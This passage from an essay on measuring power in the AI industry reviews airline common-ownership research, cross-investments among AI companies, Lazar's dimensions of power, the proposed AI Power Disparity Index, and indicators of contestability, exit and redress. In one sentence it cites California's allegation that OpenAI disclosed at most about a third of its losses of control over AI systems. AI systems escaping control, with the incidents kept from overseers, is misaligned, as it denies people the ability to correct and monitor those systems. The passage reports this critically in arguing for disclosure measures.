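The best-known evidence on common ownership comes from airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu studied fares on American routes from 2001 to 2014. Large asset managers held shares in several competing airlines, and these overlaps raised concentration by about ten times the amount that made antitrust agencies suspicious of a merger. The researchers found that fares on a given route rose when the overlap increased, and estimated that tickets cost 3% to 7% more than they would have with separate owners.

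Fares and overlap in ownership might have risen together for some other reason, such as a recovering economy, so Azar and colleagues also looked at the asset manager BlackRock's purchase of its competitor Barclays Global Investors in 2009. The deal had little to do with airlines, but it increased the overlap more on some routes than on others, and fares rose more on those routes.

Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) reexamined the data and attributed the correlation to market shares rather than to who owned or controlled the airlines. A fund's stake in an airline is the same on every route, so differences in the MHHI between routes in any one quarter come from market shares. Those shares also respond to fares, because an airline that raises its prices loses passengers. Fares and the MHHI could therefore be correlated even if ownership had no effect. In 2017, another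 team that included O'Brien had also found no evidence that shared ownership raised fares. Azar and colleagues have defended their result, and economists still disagree about it.

Critics also ask how a fund would keep fares high. It may not have to discuss prices with an airline, which its managers are unlikely to do. A shareholder in only one airline might press it to start a price war, but a fund with shares in several would have no reason to. If fares stayed high because nobody pressed for lower ones, the funds would have affected passengers without planning to, much as U.S. Steel affected Gary by keeping quiet. They would also be hard to blame, because no single investor would have decided that fares should rise.

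### Overlapping stakes in AI

AI companies have similar ties. In November 2025 Microsoft, which then owned about 27% of OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The *New York Times* reported in March 2025 that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seats.

Google's stake in Anthropic shows why the right to profits and the right to vote should be treated separately. Suppose a subscriber who brings Google $10 a month in profit switches from Gemini to Claude and brings Anthropic the same amount. Google loses $10 but has a claim on $1.40 of Anthropic's gain, so it has slightly less reason to compete for her. Google also earns money by renting chips to Anthropic. Because Google has no votes, its stake gives Anthropic's managers no similar reason to compete less with Google.

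According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Anthropic gets most of its computing capacity from Amazon and Google. A company that supplies a rival's computing capacity has power over that rival, which has a reason to avoid offending it. Neither company's share of chatbot visits would reveal this power.

Vanguard and BlackRock, the largest managers of index funds, own shares in Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company. But the founders of Google and Meta hold special shares that give them more than half of the votes at their companies. The modified Herfindahl-Hirschman index (MHHI), a measure of market concentration that accounts for shared ownership, would therefore show much more concentration among these companies if it were based on shares owned rather than votes.

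All this suggests that the industry is somewhat less competitive than market shares imply when each company is counted separately, but it is too early to say by how much. Researchers still disagree about whether shared ownership raises airfares, despite many years of public fare data, and contracts between AI companies often contain rights that outsiders cannot see.

### How much, over what and over how many

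Even a perfect measure of how sales or chips are divided among companies would not show what those companies can do to people. Lazar suggests judging power by its degree, its scope and the number of people subject to it. Degree means how large and robust the effects on a person are, including the risks she is exposed to. A company that can decide whether she lives has a greater degree of power over her than one that picks her advertisements. Scope means how much of her life the power covers. The blacksmith's owner has power of enormous degree and scope over one man, while OpenAI has much less power over each of the 1.2 billion people it says use ChatGPT every week.

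Small effects can still add up. Lazar imagines somebody who can slightly influence every voter in an evenly divided country. If ten million people vote and each becomes 0.1 percentage points more likely to choose one candidate, that candidate can expect to win by about 20,000 votes. Whoever exerted the influence may have chosen the government, even though no individual voter has much to complain about.

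Lazar uses "concentration" to mean the number of people subject to someone's power, which is very different from what the HHI measures. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the HHI for visits to the seven chatbots fell from about 5,577 to 3,968 as Gemini and Claude grew, but visits to ChatGPT fell by only 2%. The market became much less concentrated by this measure, while OpenAI's power over its users may hardly have changed. Competition probably made it easier for them to leave, but the HHI does not measure that directly. Two companies that share a market could also each double their users without changing the HHI.

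Lazar's three dimensions are more useful as a list of what to find out than as inputs to a formula. Lazar offers no way to combine them, and Dahl's doubts about comparing a professor with a police force are a reason to be wary of trying.

### An index without scores

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), by Kim, Kuehnert, Lazar and two colleagues, proposes a framework for tracking such differences across the whole AI industry, and a way of completing it. It does not yet score anyone.

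The framework compares four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. For each group's power over each of the others, it asks about six dimensions, which draw mainly on Dahl:

- bases, the resources A can use, such as data, money or chips
- means, the ways A can use them, such as passing a law or funding research
- scope, the aspects of B's behaviour that A can affect
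- degree, how much A can change the probability of each response
- the cost to A of exerting influence
- the cost to B

The number of Bs reflects how many people or organisations A affects. Four groups make twelve relationships, since each can have power over the other three, and measuring each relationship on six dimensions makes 72 entries. Kim and colleagues suggest that the final index might split the technology sector into ten parts, which would make thirteen actors, 156 relationships and 936 entries. Many of those entries would need several indicators.

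Some indicators would be fairly easy to collect, such as spending or computing capacity. Others would be rough substitutes, such as counting an organisation's press releases to estimate its ability to influence the political agenda. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a company can publish many press releases and still have little effect on what the news covers.

The proposed way to settle the index's details is the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. Facilitators would begin with an open discussion of whether the index makes sense, then ask which groups, indicators and data to use. After each round they would summarise the answers and let participants revise their own, until the answers stopped changing much. Anonymity is important because the experts have power over one another. A campaigner might hesitate to contradict a famous professor or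 a company that funds her organisation.

Kim and colleagues judge that the largest gaps are between the technology sector and everyone else, and that the sector is gaining power. They cite cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. The growth in investment supports this fairly well. But cheaper hardware and widely available models could equally help a university that previously had neither, so showing that these trends favor the sector would require evidence about who benefits.

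Indifferent power is hard to capture in the framework, which adopts a definition on which A has power only if A's wants or intentions change what B does in a direction consistent with A's wants. The miller has no wishes about the households below his mill, so the index might record no power over them even when they start carrying water by hand. Like Dahl's measure, it would probably also miss losses that people do not respond to. Kim and colleagues also consider only power that somebody exercises, which leaves out the kind slaveholder unless his ownership already changes how the blacksmith behaves.

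The cost to B also needs clarifying, because it is the cost of complying with A in the list of dimensions but the cost of refusing in the accompanying diagram. Suppose an employer asks a worker to stay ten minutes late and would dismiss her if she said no. She would lose almost nothing by complying but could lose her home if she refused. Only the cost of refusing would show how much power the employer has.

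Kim and colleagues want the index to track changes in power over time rather than eliminate every difference, since governments should have more power than companies to make rules. They warn against reducing an organisation's power to one figure, but they also call the index a composite measure and allow for adding the dimensions together. Publishing the figures separately would be safer, because users' freedom to leave a company should not offset its large budget in a total.

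### Whether people can object, leave or get redress

If two towns each have a single broadband company, the HHI is 10,000 in both. Suppose customers in one town can complain to an official who can order a refund or block a price rise, while customers in the other can only write to the company. The people in the second town are much more exposed to uncontrolled power, even though the HHI is the same. A low HHI can also be misleading. In a city where twenty landlords each own 5% of the apartments, the HHI is only 500, but all twenty could still turn Sandy away because she lacks a deposit.

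Heitzig and Potham's metric estimates the goals a person could reach, which is closer to what matters here, but they have tested it only in a small simulation. Simpler indicators could already help. People's power to contest a company's decisions could be measured by how many days' notice the company gives before withdrawing a model, and by how often somebody outside the company reverses its decisions. Another useful indicator would be the share of serious incidents the company makes public. If California's allegations are correct, OpenAI disclosed at most about a third of its losses of control. Kim and colleagues' index could include some of these indicators, because it would also measure civil society's power over the technology sector, for example through audits and lawsuits.

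How easily people and companies can leave is harder to observe. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) cites a finding by the data company Sensor Tower that people are becoming more willing to switch between assistants. This is encouraging, but the people who switch may be those with the least to lose. Better indicators would be how many hours a heavy user needs to get her work running equally well elsewhere, and whether she can take her old conversations with her. For Anthropic, a useful measure would be how quickly it could replace the chips it rents from Google. It was using about 6% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and few other owners could supply that much at short notice. Hugging Face had no realistic way of leaving, so a survey of customers would not have recorded its exposure to OpenAI's tests.

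Researchers could measure redress by the share of injured people who receive compensation, how long they wait, and how the cost of bringing a claim compares with what they lost. They should also compare the penalty with the company's gain, since a company has little reason to change if the fine is less than the safeguards would have cost.

Companies already count complaints, so the number is a convenient measure, but people who don't complain may still be dissatisfied, as in Gary. To find out whether they are, researchers would have to ask them why they never complained, and check how often complaints changed the company's decision.
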